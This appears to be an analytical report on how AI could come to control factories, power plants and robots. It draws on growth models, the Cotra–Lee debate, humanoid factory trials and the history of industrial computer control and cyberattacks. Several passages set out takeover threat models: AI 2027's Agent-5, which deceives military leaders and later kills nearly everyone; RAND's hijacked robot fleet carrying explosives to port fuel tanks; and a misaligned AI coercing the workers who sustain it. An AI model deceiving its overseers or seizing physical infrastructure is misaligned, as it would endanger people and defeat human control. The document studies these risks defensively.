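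Forethought also suggests that authoritarian states may have an advantage. They might hold down consumption to reinvest more, or ignore environmental rules that slow other countries. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such states could lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the industrial one. In Binder's model, if two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one does so while the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much after two years. But a democracy can also save heavily when it feels threatened, as several did in the Second World War. Binder worries more about what automation would do to democracies. A government that no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers has less reason to listen to them, much like governments that live on oil revenue today.

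### Objections to the growth argument

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder estimates that building the industrial plant for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Solar or nuclear power could replace it, but he expects doubling times would then be closer to two years than one. His solar estimate included only four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader that this isn't enough. He is less worried about metals because mining is about 1% of output and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

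Construction time matters less than one might expect. Most factories take one or two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder counts about half the building time as delay, because the materials arrive gradually. Raising the delay for buildings from six months to two years lengthens the doubling time from just over a year to about 1.4 years, before he allows for costlier mining.

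Permits add to that construction time. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among the nine counterarguments to explosive growth that it reviews. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder accepts that regulation will slow growth but thinks it can't stop it for good, because any state or country that holds back will see another get rich and come under pressure to follow. States would be competing much as firms do, but for much larger gains. A government has to expect those gains before it acts, though, and most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth.

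One reason for their doubt is that some work may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain with weak links, in which every task is essential, so even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. That depends on whether a former accountant, for example, can learn the remaining task, which is harder if the task is making the machines that print advanced chips, because very few people know how to do it. Readers of Binder's posts raised chip production as a likely bottleneck. He was sceptical, because chips are a small part of the capital his model needs, but said he hadn't studied the problem in detail.

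Another reader wondered who would buy so much output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. In Binder's model the factories mostly buy from one another, but that doesn't explain why their owners would want so many factories. Someone suggested an arms race. The reader objected that this was a special scenario and not a normal extension of today's economy, which seems right. The fastest growth is most plausible where governments are the buyers, because a frightened government may never think it has enough drones, while consumers eventually have enough cars.

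A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) raised the most basic objection, that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to the AI he assumes, and that his attempts to automate his own job had failed. His calculation gives a government a reason to care who automates first, but not to connect today's AI to a waterworks, since that would add no robots.

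### Special economic zones in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* describes how governments might get around the caution of individual plant owners. In the version where the US-China race continues, a superintelligent AI called Agent-5 persuades the American military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs tell their own government the same about America. Military leaders put aside their discomfort about taking people out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where the authorities cut red tape and AI acts as central planner.

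Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for the high salaries. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building the factories. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy doubles in less than a year, helped by outside trade. More zones open around the world in 2029. In 2030 the AI, which was misaligned all along, kills nearly everyone.

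The zones replace most of the decisions on which the sceptics rely with a single decision by a national government. Narayanan and Kapoor expect thousands of cautious organisations to test AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important, but a zone has no existing plant with a cautious manager and no ordinary controls to go back to.

But the scenario reaches that decision by making the large assumptions that Agent-5 is already far more capable than any person and that most senior officials already trust its advice. AI 2027 says that its authors don't recommend many of the choices in the story, and that at this point they are guessing at the strategy of something smarter than themselves. Countries have long used special zones to attract factories, so a government could create such a zone without a superintelligence to persuade it, but letting an AI plan the whole zone would be new.

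### What governments are paying for

Actual policy in 2025 and 2026 is much more modest, and most of it subsidises adoption without specifying what the AI may control.

China has the most explicit targets. Its State Council published an "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 that aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. In January 2026, the industry ministry and other agencies published a plan for manufacturing, with 2027 goals that include 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 showcase uses of AI in factories. An "industrial agent" could be a program that adjusts a furnace or one that answers questions about the furnace's manual, so a factory could help meet the target without letting AI control any equipment. But officials who have to meet a target have a reason to encourage factories to connect AI to equipment when plant managers might otherwise wait.

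In the United States, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for federal investment in robotics, drones and new manufacturing technology, and for faster permits for data centres, chip factories and energy projects. This resembles the zones in *AI 2027* in one way, since the government is clearing obstacles to construction for strategic reasons. But faster building permits don't change who may operate a plant's equipment. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closer to funding AI that directs physical work. The order instructs the Department of Energy to review which laboratories and production facilities could run experiments and manufacturing under AI direction. These are mostly research sites, where a failed batch costs less than it would in a refinery.

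The European Union's main programme is the Apply AI Strategy. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports €1 billion in funding calls for the strategy, to support uptake in industry and the public sector. One of its projects is a network of medical screening centres that use AI. This is closer to giving AI an advisory role than giving it control, assuming a doctor still decides on the treatment. *Apply AI* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a plan organised by sector, with an observatory to monitor the effects in each. The observatory could help show how much control firms give to AI if it collects that information.

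The European Commission also wanted a prominent figure to drive industrial policy on AI. Critics called the idea a publicity exercise, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy*. In June 2026 the Commission gave the job to Jim Hagemann Snabe, who suspended his roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai during his mandate, according to the Commission's notice of the appointment. His job is to write a report recommending ways to strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty. The role is part of a wider Commission effort to expand computing infrastructure, data, skills and the use of AI. Computing infrastructure can serve a chatbot or a control system equally well, so this effort could fund AI that gives advice or AI that controls equipment.

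Rivalry between states can also lead a government to restrict AI. The United States and its allies control exports of AI chips, which Forethought treats as a possible first step towards outgrowing authoritarian countries. For similar reasons, a government could bar models made in a rival country from its power stations and waterworks. If those models were the cheapest, a ban would raise c for any plant whose operator had planned to use one, and some operators would delay the project.

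A subsidy for domestic models could lower c again, and the ban would then affect whose AI a power station uses more than whether it uses AI. A ban based on country of origin would exclude a foreign model that only summarises maintenance records but allow a domestic model with write access to the turbines. This makes sense if the main danger is a foreign government with influence over the supplier, but it doesn't protect against a misaligned domestic model.

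## Robots and automated factories

A turbine can only spin faster, slow down or stop, whichever AI runs it, and an AI with write access to the heated vessel's oil valve can do little worse than overheat a batch. A general-purpose robot gives an AI wider access because nobody can list in advance everything the robot might do. Suppose the vessel's owner buys one to carry sample bottles to the laboratory. A robot that can handle the bottles may also be able to unplug the thermometer that triggers the vessel's automatic shutdown. Limiting the robot's speed or force wouldn't prevent this, since unplugging something takes little of either.

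A robot's abilities can also change after its owner has bought it. Older industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed for one station. Newer ones run on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so a supplier can add a task by sending new software. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone and car maker, has tried such a model in a block of flats, where it worked through more than 50 tasks in three rooms over half an hour, including clearing rubbish and putting things away, according to 凤凰网's *小米机器人进厂完成8小时长时作业 具身基座模型启动试运营* (2026). Such a model has much broader abilities than a narrow learned controller, even when its owner gives it only one job.

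### One model for a whole fleet

A supplier can train a model once and copy it to every robot it has sold, so improvements and mistakes both reach all of them quickly. Suppose 1,000 robots each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. On average, one fails each day. Now suppose the robots never fail separately, but the supplier sends a daily update that has a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling them all. About once in three years, all 1,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same, but a warehouse with enough staff to fetch one robot a day can't cope with 1,000 at once.

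In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that future robots could be "one software update or hack away" from carrying out an attacker's instructions if many of them share a vulnerability. They count drones and self-driving cars as robots. The attacker might be a state, a criminal or a misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). In their example, robots and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and locomotives block the railway.

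That attack would need explosives and a large number of capable robots that share a flaw, so it applies to a possible future fleet rather than today's robots. Vermeer and colleagues think most robots will do more good than harm. They worry mainly about machines that can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an AGI, and they point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid.

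Vermeer and colleagues think existing practice could limit the risk from most robots. Engineers already have procedures for securing cyber-physical systems, which are computers that sense and move physical things, and the works they cite include the NIST handbook on operational technology. But the procedures help only if owners apply them properly, and the SANS survey suggests that many owners don't know whether their AI can send commands to equipment.

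Some of the policies that Vermeer and colleagues offer for discussion would make a fleet of robots harder to hijack. Robots could be limited to receiving updates by cable at an authorised charging station. They could ignore wireless signals unless an authorised person sent them over an encrypted channel. Each robot's controller could use a narrower AI instead of an AGI for navigation and the task at hand, and an AGI could be barred from writing or loading a new controller without a person's authorisation. Designers could also leave out any arm, sensor or processor that the job doesn't require.

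Connecting robots by cable helps keep outsiders from reaching them, but it doesn't stop a bad update from the supplier. Owners could reduce that risk by installing each update on a few robots first and waiting before updating the rest. This would catch faults that appear within days, but not a misaligned AI that behaved well until the whole fleet was running it.

Restricting what robots can do also costs money. Vermeer and colleagues see few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of abilities across the board without harming competitiveness, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. A manufacturer might obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to start while the industry is young, when designs and standards are cheaper to change.

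### What robots do in factories now

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects yearly installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

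Its latest comparison of robots with manufacturing workers uses figures for 2024. The last column here follows from the one before it.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Workers per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
| Singapore | 818 | 12 |
| Germany | 449 | 22 |
| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 33 |
| China | 166 | 60 |
| World average | 132 | 76 |

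China has by far the most robots, about 2 million in 2024, but IFR ranks it only 22nd in robots per factory worker because it has so many factory workers. Even in South Korea, factory workers outnumber robots eight to one. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in one place. An AI that took control of one could wreck whatever was within the arm's reach, but it couldn't move the arm to another building.

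Humanoid robots, which have arms and hands and usually legs, might be able to do factory jobs that still need a person. Few have done real factory work so far. The best-documented case is BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where two robots from the Californian company Figure AI completed an 11-month pilot in 2025. They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture for a conventional robot arm to weld (Assembly Magazine, 2025). People usually do this loading. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives totals of more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour.

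In February 2025 the company's founder, Brett Adcock, had said a "fleet" of its robots was already at work for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until sometime in March, one robot had been practising in the body shop outside working hours. The robots later did production work but went back to Figure AI when the pilot ended, whereas the controller at Yokkaichi stayed in routine use after its trial.

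In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced a new project at Spartanburg with the next model, Figure 03. The robot takes unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. It works four to five hours on a charge, and another robot can take over while it recharges. In Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, BMW said it was still validating the job and gave no target for the number of robots.

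Xiaomi is testing humanoid robots in its car factory. After four months of improvements, they reached a 98% success rate in some tasks, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Parolari's *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (2026) explains that the robots keep to a 76-second cycle, but people still have to step in. A station on that cycle repeats its task about 380 times in eight hours, so at a 98% success rate it fails seven or eight times a shift. In November, Xiaomi announced that a newer robot had worked a full eight-hour shift for the first time, sorting side covers for the cars' centre consoles.

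Other Chinese trials are similarly narrow. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports results from the companies involved. At an electronics manufacturer, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Another G2, on a line that makes seat-belt parts, cut the time for one job from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Robots from the sewing-technology company Aitu separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, but only for one type of fabric and product. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says robots can do individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

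It is harder to find out how much people steer these robots from a distance. This matters because a firm has hardly given an AI access to anything if a person is steering the robot. A success rate doesn't show how much steering people do, because a robot with a skilled remote operator could achieve the same rate. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) mentions doubts about how autonomous the two robots were in Xiaomi's video of the eight-hour shift. BMW at least set a goal for human interventions in its pilot, alongside goals for speed and accuracy.

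Most of the large numbers for humanoid robots come from plans. The warehouse company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). In Germany, BMW Group planned a pilot at its Leipzig plant from summer 2026 with a robot from the technology company Hexagon. Chinese authorities want the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. Figure AI can build 12,000 robots a year and hopes to reach 100,000 within four years, but its capacity doesn't show how many robots it has built or how many are doing useful work.

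GXO would get its robots as a service. Under such contracts, the supplier usually owns the robots and maintains their software, so it decides what they can do after the warehouse company has let them in.

### General Motors and the unstaffed factory

Firms have tried to do without factory workers before. In the 1980s General Motors was losing customers to Japanese carmakers, and its chairman, Roger Smith, spent tens of billions of dollars modernising the company. He hoped for "lights-out" factories, so called because robots can work in the dark. GM went furthest at a plant in Saginaw, Michigan, which was supposed to make axles with hardly anyone on the floor. The company gave up on it in the early 1990s.

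The problems were most visible at GM's Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots and thousands of workers. Robots in the paint shop sprayed one another instead of the cars. Months after opening, the plant was building cars at roughly half the planned rate.

Meanwhile, GM and Toyota were running a plant together in Fremont, California. It had much less automation, and most of its workers came from the failed GM plant previously on the site. Using Toyota's methods, they built cars with fewer defects and far fewer hours of labour than GM's other plants. GM had tried to use robots to gain an advantage that came largely from the way Toyota organised work. Some older plants in McElheran and colleagues' survey similarly lost good management routines when they adopted AI.

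A few factories run almost without people. The Japanese company Fanuc says its robots have been assembling other robots since 2001, for up to 30 days at a stretch with nobody on the floor. A Philips factory in the Netherlands used more than a hundred robot arms to make electric shavers, with a few dozen people on each shift.

These factories make a limited range of small products, and engineers can design the parts for robots to assemble. The parts arrive in known positions. Fanuc also makes the robots it uses, so it knows how to repair them. GM, by contrast, introduced new robots, a new plant and new car models at the same time, and a car has far more parts and variants than a shaver. Fanuc also runs unattended only for a limited time before people return to maintain the machines and bring in materials.

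Newer AI could help with one of GM's difficulties because it copes better with misplaced objects. At Spartanburg, for instance, containers don't always arrive in the same position, and Figure 03 adjusts. But robots must be much more reliable to run a whole line than a single station. If a car passes through 50 robot stations and each succeeds 98% of the time, only 36% of cars get through without a failure (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.9% per station, 95% do. Until robots are that reliable, somebody has to stand by to fix failures.

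### When AI could do without people

Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Lee debated in Asterisk in 2026 how long AI will need human workers. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that could keep themselves running and increase in number if every human died. They would have to mine the quartz, make the chips, run the power stations and repair the robots that did this work. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that point would soon stop working.

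Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who argues that people can keep control of physical resources, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

They disagree first about what holds robots back. Lee thinks it is partly the hands, because a human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" are a bigger obstacle than their bodies, as she thinks they were for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without hardware changes. Aitu's trials give some support to Lee, since the company finds fabric difficult because too much force distorts it and too little lets it slip. The trials also partly support Cotra,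 because Lou's remaining problem is that the robot can't adapt its movements to unfamiliar materials, which is largely a matter of learning.

Lee considers repair even more important. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the relevant human abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones. Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, have spread more slowly than he expected. When he visited the company six years earlier, he thought they would soon be everywhere, and they still aren't, although the company has grown a lot since then.

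Cotra asks whether people should extrapolate if production of good robots starts to double every year. Ten doublings from Figure AI's capacity of 12,000 robots a year would give about 12 million a year, in line with the millions of bodies she thinks a reasonably large AI population would need. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production gets going, but lower costs don't make the robots last. A million robots that each broke down once a week would need about 143,000 repairs a day. Robots could eventually do those repairs, but only if they were reliable enough that repairs outpaced breakdowns.

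Another of Lee's reasons is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments.

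Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be profitable. It would save wages, but if human labor isn't what limits output, it wouldn't produce many more chips. He also thinks that most routine work there is probably automated already, and that the remaining staff are needed when something breaks. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to outpace the expansion of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, which would put a high price on anything that helped build more factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but wonders whether the bottleneck is expertise that is hard to move out of Taiwan.

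Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on humanoids alone, because very capable AI might design small, self-replicating machines based on biology and skip ordinary robots. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. For ordinary robots, they largely agree on what to watch over the next few years: production numbers, the quality of the hands, and the cost of buying and repairing the machines. The factory trials of 2026 show progress on single tasks but provide little evidence about durability, since a full shift is a milestone for a humanoid and Lee compares humanoids with a body that works for 10 to 30 years.

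### What workers can withhold

As long as AI-run equipment needs workers, they can stop it without touching its controls by refusing to bring materials or repair the machines. How long this takes depends on the site. By Fanuc's figures, a factory like its own could keep running for a month. The Figure 03 robot would stop within five hours if it couldn't recharge, but it charges wirelessly, so it doesn't need a person to plug it in.

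Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of workers to sustain them, far too many for a misaligned AI to bribe or threaten. If automation cut this to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people would be enough to sustain it. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain behind AI and track the number of workers as it falls.

Lee doubts that the number of people needed will fall to thousands before robots can do everything. He expects robots to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to people, who have to be wherever the work is. A mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and other jobs involve climbing telephone poles or crawling under buildings. But he accepts that, a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, an AI could in theory run a society whose workers wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He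 thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

Workers can refuse only if they realise something is wrong, and a single technician who refuses is easy to replace. The owner of a plant could more simply switch the robots off, but by then the plant may depend on them. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after a large robot attack, the trained people needed to restore services might be scarce because robots had taken over their work. In China's garment industry, Lou says, far more workers retire or leave each year than robots replace. A factory that used robots to fill those jobs could stop the machines quickly, but it would then have to find people who could still sew.

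## How plants adopted computers and networks, and when security followed

Clothing makers, textile mills and printers were among the first manufacturers to drive their machines with electric motors, because they needed cleanliness and a steady speed. The first motor probably went into a factory in 1883, but electricity took nearly four decades to become the main source of power in American factories. People who expect AI to spread slowly often cite this delay. Those who expect it to spread quickly can cite industrial computers, because owners connected their plants to networks long before they secured them.

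### Electric motors in old factories

In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. When owners first bought electric motors, they replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a Connecticut textile mill where one motor drove 1,200 looms.

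This saved little. A small workshop could gain by buying electricity, since small steam engines wasted fuel, but for a large factory steam was still cheaper. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. The machines could then be arranged in the order of the work instead of in rows along a shaft, and removing the overhead shafts made room for cranes and improved the light. These changes required a different building. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who blamed the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

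Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power for American factory machinery in 1900. Electric motors overtook them by 1920 and reached 78% in 1929. *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001) estimates that electricity's share took twenty years to rise from 5% to 50%, from 1899 to 1919. By Devine's figures, growth in output per hour of work then rose from 1.3% a year before 1919 to 3.1% a year afterwards. A few old plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

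Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course. They point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that factories also had to change how they hired and trained people, because workers in the new layouts had more freedom to make decisions. Firms could learn how only by experimenting.

Atkeson and Kehoe's mathematical model of the delay helps show when it should recur. It assumes that manufacturers know their old plants well and that the new technology is available only in a new plant. Without either of these assumptions, the transition is almost immediate. The controller at Yokkaichi needed no new plant, since it moved two valves that were already there. AI of that kind could therefore spread faster than electric motors did, while AI that needs a factory designed around robots should spread more slowly. Atkeson and Kehoe chose their assumptions to explain electrification,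 so the model's success in reproducing it is weak evidence about anything else. They also cite an older argument that owners delay buying a technology when they expect a better version soon. This applies strongly to AI models, which improve within months.

### Computers that adjusted set points

Engineers thought of using digital computers to run plants in the 1940s, almost as soon as such computers existed. They had to wait for machines that were small, reliable and cheap enough, according to *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995). In 1959, Texaco put a polymerisation unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, under the closed-loop control of an RW-300 computer. The unit became more efficient and its replacement catalyst cost less, according to the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*.

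Owners feared that the computer would break down. In *How To Plan Computer Control*, Phister (1959), director of engineering at the RW-300's manufacturer, explains that the company dealt with this by having the computer change only the set points of ordinary controllers. If the computer failed, other devices held the set points where they were, the controllers kept working, and an operator took over. Phister expected a failure every couple of months or so and told owners to keep their operators in training for it.

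The argument for buying a computer was financial. A system cost $200,000 to $300,000, and Phister wanted it to pay for itself within two years. A $250,000 system expected to improve a process by 2% would meet that target only if the process added at least $6.25m a year to the value of its raw materials (0.02 × $6.25m = $125,000, half the price), which limited the market to large plants. Before installing the computer, two to six engineers spent four to eight months writing equations for the process and testing them against past records, much as Yokogawa later tested its controller at Yokkaichi.

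Phister also argued against advisory mode, in which a separate computer would print "operating guides" for the staff. Some people thought this would be less expensive. He replied that raw materials and other conditions changed several times a day, and sometimes every minute, so the guides would be either out of date or too long to use. He was selling the connected version, but nearly sixty years later Google's data-centre operators also found advice too much work to carry out.

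Staff did not always let a plant's computer control the process. International Paper put IBM computers in many of its mills in the 1960s. William Richardson, an engineer there, recalls in *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) that he was "a bit spooked" when he first saw a computer turning the knobs on a control panel. Its programs worked, but he often found people running the process by hand, and the computers ended up doing little more than collecting data. A survey of how many mills had computer control would not have shown how often people ran the process themselves.

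### Doing without a manual fallback

The next step was to let the computer move the valves directly. Imperial Chemical Industries did this in 1962 at a soda ash plant in England, where one computer read 224 measurements and controlled 129 valves (Åström and Kumar, 2014, *Control*). *Direct digital control at the threshold* (Kloch and Schoeffler, 1964) gives an estimated saving of $500 to $1,000 per control loop, or up to $200,000 for a plant with 200 loops, because the plant would no longer have to buy separate controllers.

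But the separate controllers had been the fallback. When one failed, the plant lost one control loop, whereas a failed computer could stop the whole process, as a broken steam engine had once stopped a whole factory. Kloch and Schoeffler write that potential users all insisted on a computer at least as reliable as the controllers it replaced. Some asked for 99.95% availability, or about four hours of downtime a year, which would have required computers ten times more reliable than those of 1964.

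International Paper's next computers were built for offices and laboratories. In the mills, vibration shook their circuit boards loose, and chemicals in the air corroded the connectors. When the computer at the mill in Panama City, Florida, failed, an engineer sometimes had to drive four hours from Mobile with a carload of spare parts, and the mill needed an extra operator until the computer was running again. The company switched to computers designed for military use and then installed them in pairs, so that one could take over from the other in less than a quarter of a second.

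It first used the pairs in Texarkana, Texas, to run batch digesters, which are pressure cookers that turn wood chips into pulp. This was a low-risk place to start, because if both computers failed, the valves would close and the pulp would keep for perhaps 15 to 30 minutes while somebody restarted the computers. In 1981, about sixteen years after its control engineers started using computers, the company opened a $650m mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, that had no manual controls and couldn't run without its computers. Executives had agreed to this after two successful projects, demonstrations on a simulated boiler, and meetings in which four suppliers admitted that they had nothing equivalent.

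The boilers at Mansfield burned a by-product of pulping, which left a bed of molten chemicals that explodes if water reaches it. Richardson's team wanted their computers to run the burner safety system as well as the ordinary controls, and showed in simulation that the computers could do both. The company's management backed the team, but industry codes required the two systems to be independent, so the safety system stayed separate.

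### Controllers for every plant

Car factories controlled their machines with cabinets of relays, and a new car model could mean rewiring the cabinets. General Motors asked the electronics industry for a standard replacement that would survive on a factory floor and that its own electricians could maintain. Åström and Kumar report that a system based on an office-style minicomputer was rejected, and that Bedford Associates and Modicon successfully demonstrated a rugged special-purpose machine in 1969. This was an early programmable logic controller. Its programs looked like the wiring diagrams that electricians already used, which made it much easier to accept.

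In 1975, Honeywell and Yokogawa, the company that later supplied the AI at Yokkaichi, introduced distributed control systems, which addressed the fear of a single failure at chemical plants and refineries. These systems divided the work among many small computers around the plant, so a fault in one left most of the others running. The first Honeywell units went to Exxon's refinery in Sarnia, Ontario, according to the *State of Technology Report* (2015) from the trade magazine *Control*.

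Computer control then spread very quickly. Åström and Kumar count 159 systems in the process industries in March 1962, 5,000 by 1970 and a million by 1980, so the number doubled about every 16 months during the 1970s. Most of the million were probably much smaller than the early machines, so the share of industry under computer control grew more slowly than the number of systems. The technology took roughly a decade to become cheap and rugged, and after that owners could install it in existing plants without waiting for the buildings to wear out.

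### How outsiders came to reach the controls

The engineers who built these systems were guarding against breakdowns, and they wanted communication mainly for getting data out. In 1959, Phister suggested that the control computer could punch its results into cards for the accounting department. Kloch and Schoeffler imagined a plant's control computer taking instructions from a second machine that also did the payroll. At the Mansfield mill, every control computer was linked to a larger one in the process control office, which supplied managers with reports and displays. The engineers planned to send commands back to the controls over the same link once the mill was running smoothly. A firm can therefore install a connection for reporting and later use it for control.

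During the 1990s, firms increasingly replaced special-purpose links with ordinary office technology, because it was cheap and worked with their other systems. Managers wanted to see production as it happened, and suppliers wanted to diagnose faults without traveling to the plant. Each connection had a good reason, but together they gave people on the internet a possible route to the plant, often without anyone having decided to create one.

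Once an intruder reached the control network, little prevented them from sending commands to the equipment. Modbus, which Modicon introduced in 1979, is still one of the most common languages for industrial equipment. A Modbus message contains the address of a device, an instruction such as reading or writing a value, and the data. It has no place for a password or signature, so the device can't verify who sent it.

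That was reasonable when the message travelled along a cable inside a locked building, because anyone who could touch the cable could probably turn the valve by hand. Early controllers also had little memory or processing power to spare. A control computer at Mansfield could hold only 64,000 words of program and data. Operators also had a safety argument against passwords, because a person locked out during an emergency might be unable to stop it.

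Buyers mostly wanted equipment from different makers to work together, and even that was hard to achieve. Factories began replacing their wiring with digital networks in the 1970s, but rival manufacturers wanted different standards, and Åström and Kumar write that there was no international standard until 2000. The organisation that maintains the Modbus protocol published a secure version in 2018, almost forty years after the original. Control equipment can stay in service for decades, so much of what was already installed kept using the original version.

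### Five incidents that changed practice

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, began to malfunction. Staff looked for technical faults for weeks before they realised that somebody was interfering. The culprit was a former employee of the contractor that had installed the control equipment, and the council had turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel, killing wildlife. A court sent him to prison for two years. Other utilities changed little at the time. American researchers published a detailed study of the case in 2008, and the case has since become a standard example in security training.

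In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged perhaps 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The attack is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching uranium. The plant was not connected to the internet, so the attack discredited the belief that isolation was enough protection. Siemens, which had made the affected controllers, released updates and a tool for detecting the software. Researchers began to examine industrial equipment much more closely and found many flaws.

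On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours, though the companies worked with damaged control systems for months. American officials went to Ukraine to study the attack and published a warning to utilities. In July 2016, the US energy regulator opened an inquiry into whether grid control centres should be isolated from the internet.

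The Triton attack was potentially the most dangerous of the five, because it targeted a safety instrumented system. In 2017, the intruders' software caused the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to detect a fault and shut the process down. Nobody was hurt. Investigators concluded that the intruders had probably been preparing to cause physical damage. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, updated its software and reminded owners to keep the controllers' key switches out of the programming position. The United States later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it held responsible.

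Colonial Pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. In May 2021, criminals locked its office computers and demanded a ransom. As far as investigators could tell, the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution and paid about $4.4m. It stayed closed for five days, and thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol. The US Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, issued its first binding cybersecurity directive three weeks after the attack. The directive required companies to report incidents and name somebody responsible for security. A second directive, in July, ordered specific protective measures.

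### How long the rules took

The main international standard for industrial security is IEC 62443, a series of documents that began at an American engineering society. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The North American grid rules are mandatory for the companies that run large power stations and transmission lines.

| Standard or rule | Year | Years after Port Arthur (1959) | Years after distributed control (1975) | Years after Maroochy (2000) |
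|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part of what became IEC 62443 | 2007 | 48 | 32 | 7 |
| Binding US approval of the grid rules | 2008 | 49 | 33 | 8 |
| IEC 62443 security requirements for whole systems | 2013 | 54 | 38 | 13 |
| IEC 62443 security requirements for individual devices | 2019 | 60 | 44 | 19 |
| US pipeline directives | 2021 | 62 | 46 | 21 |

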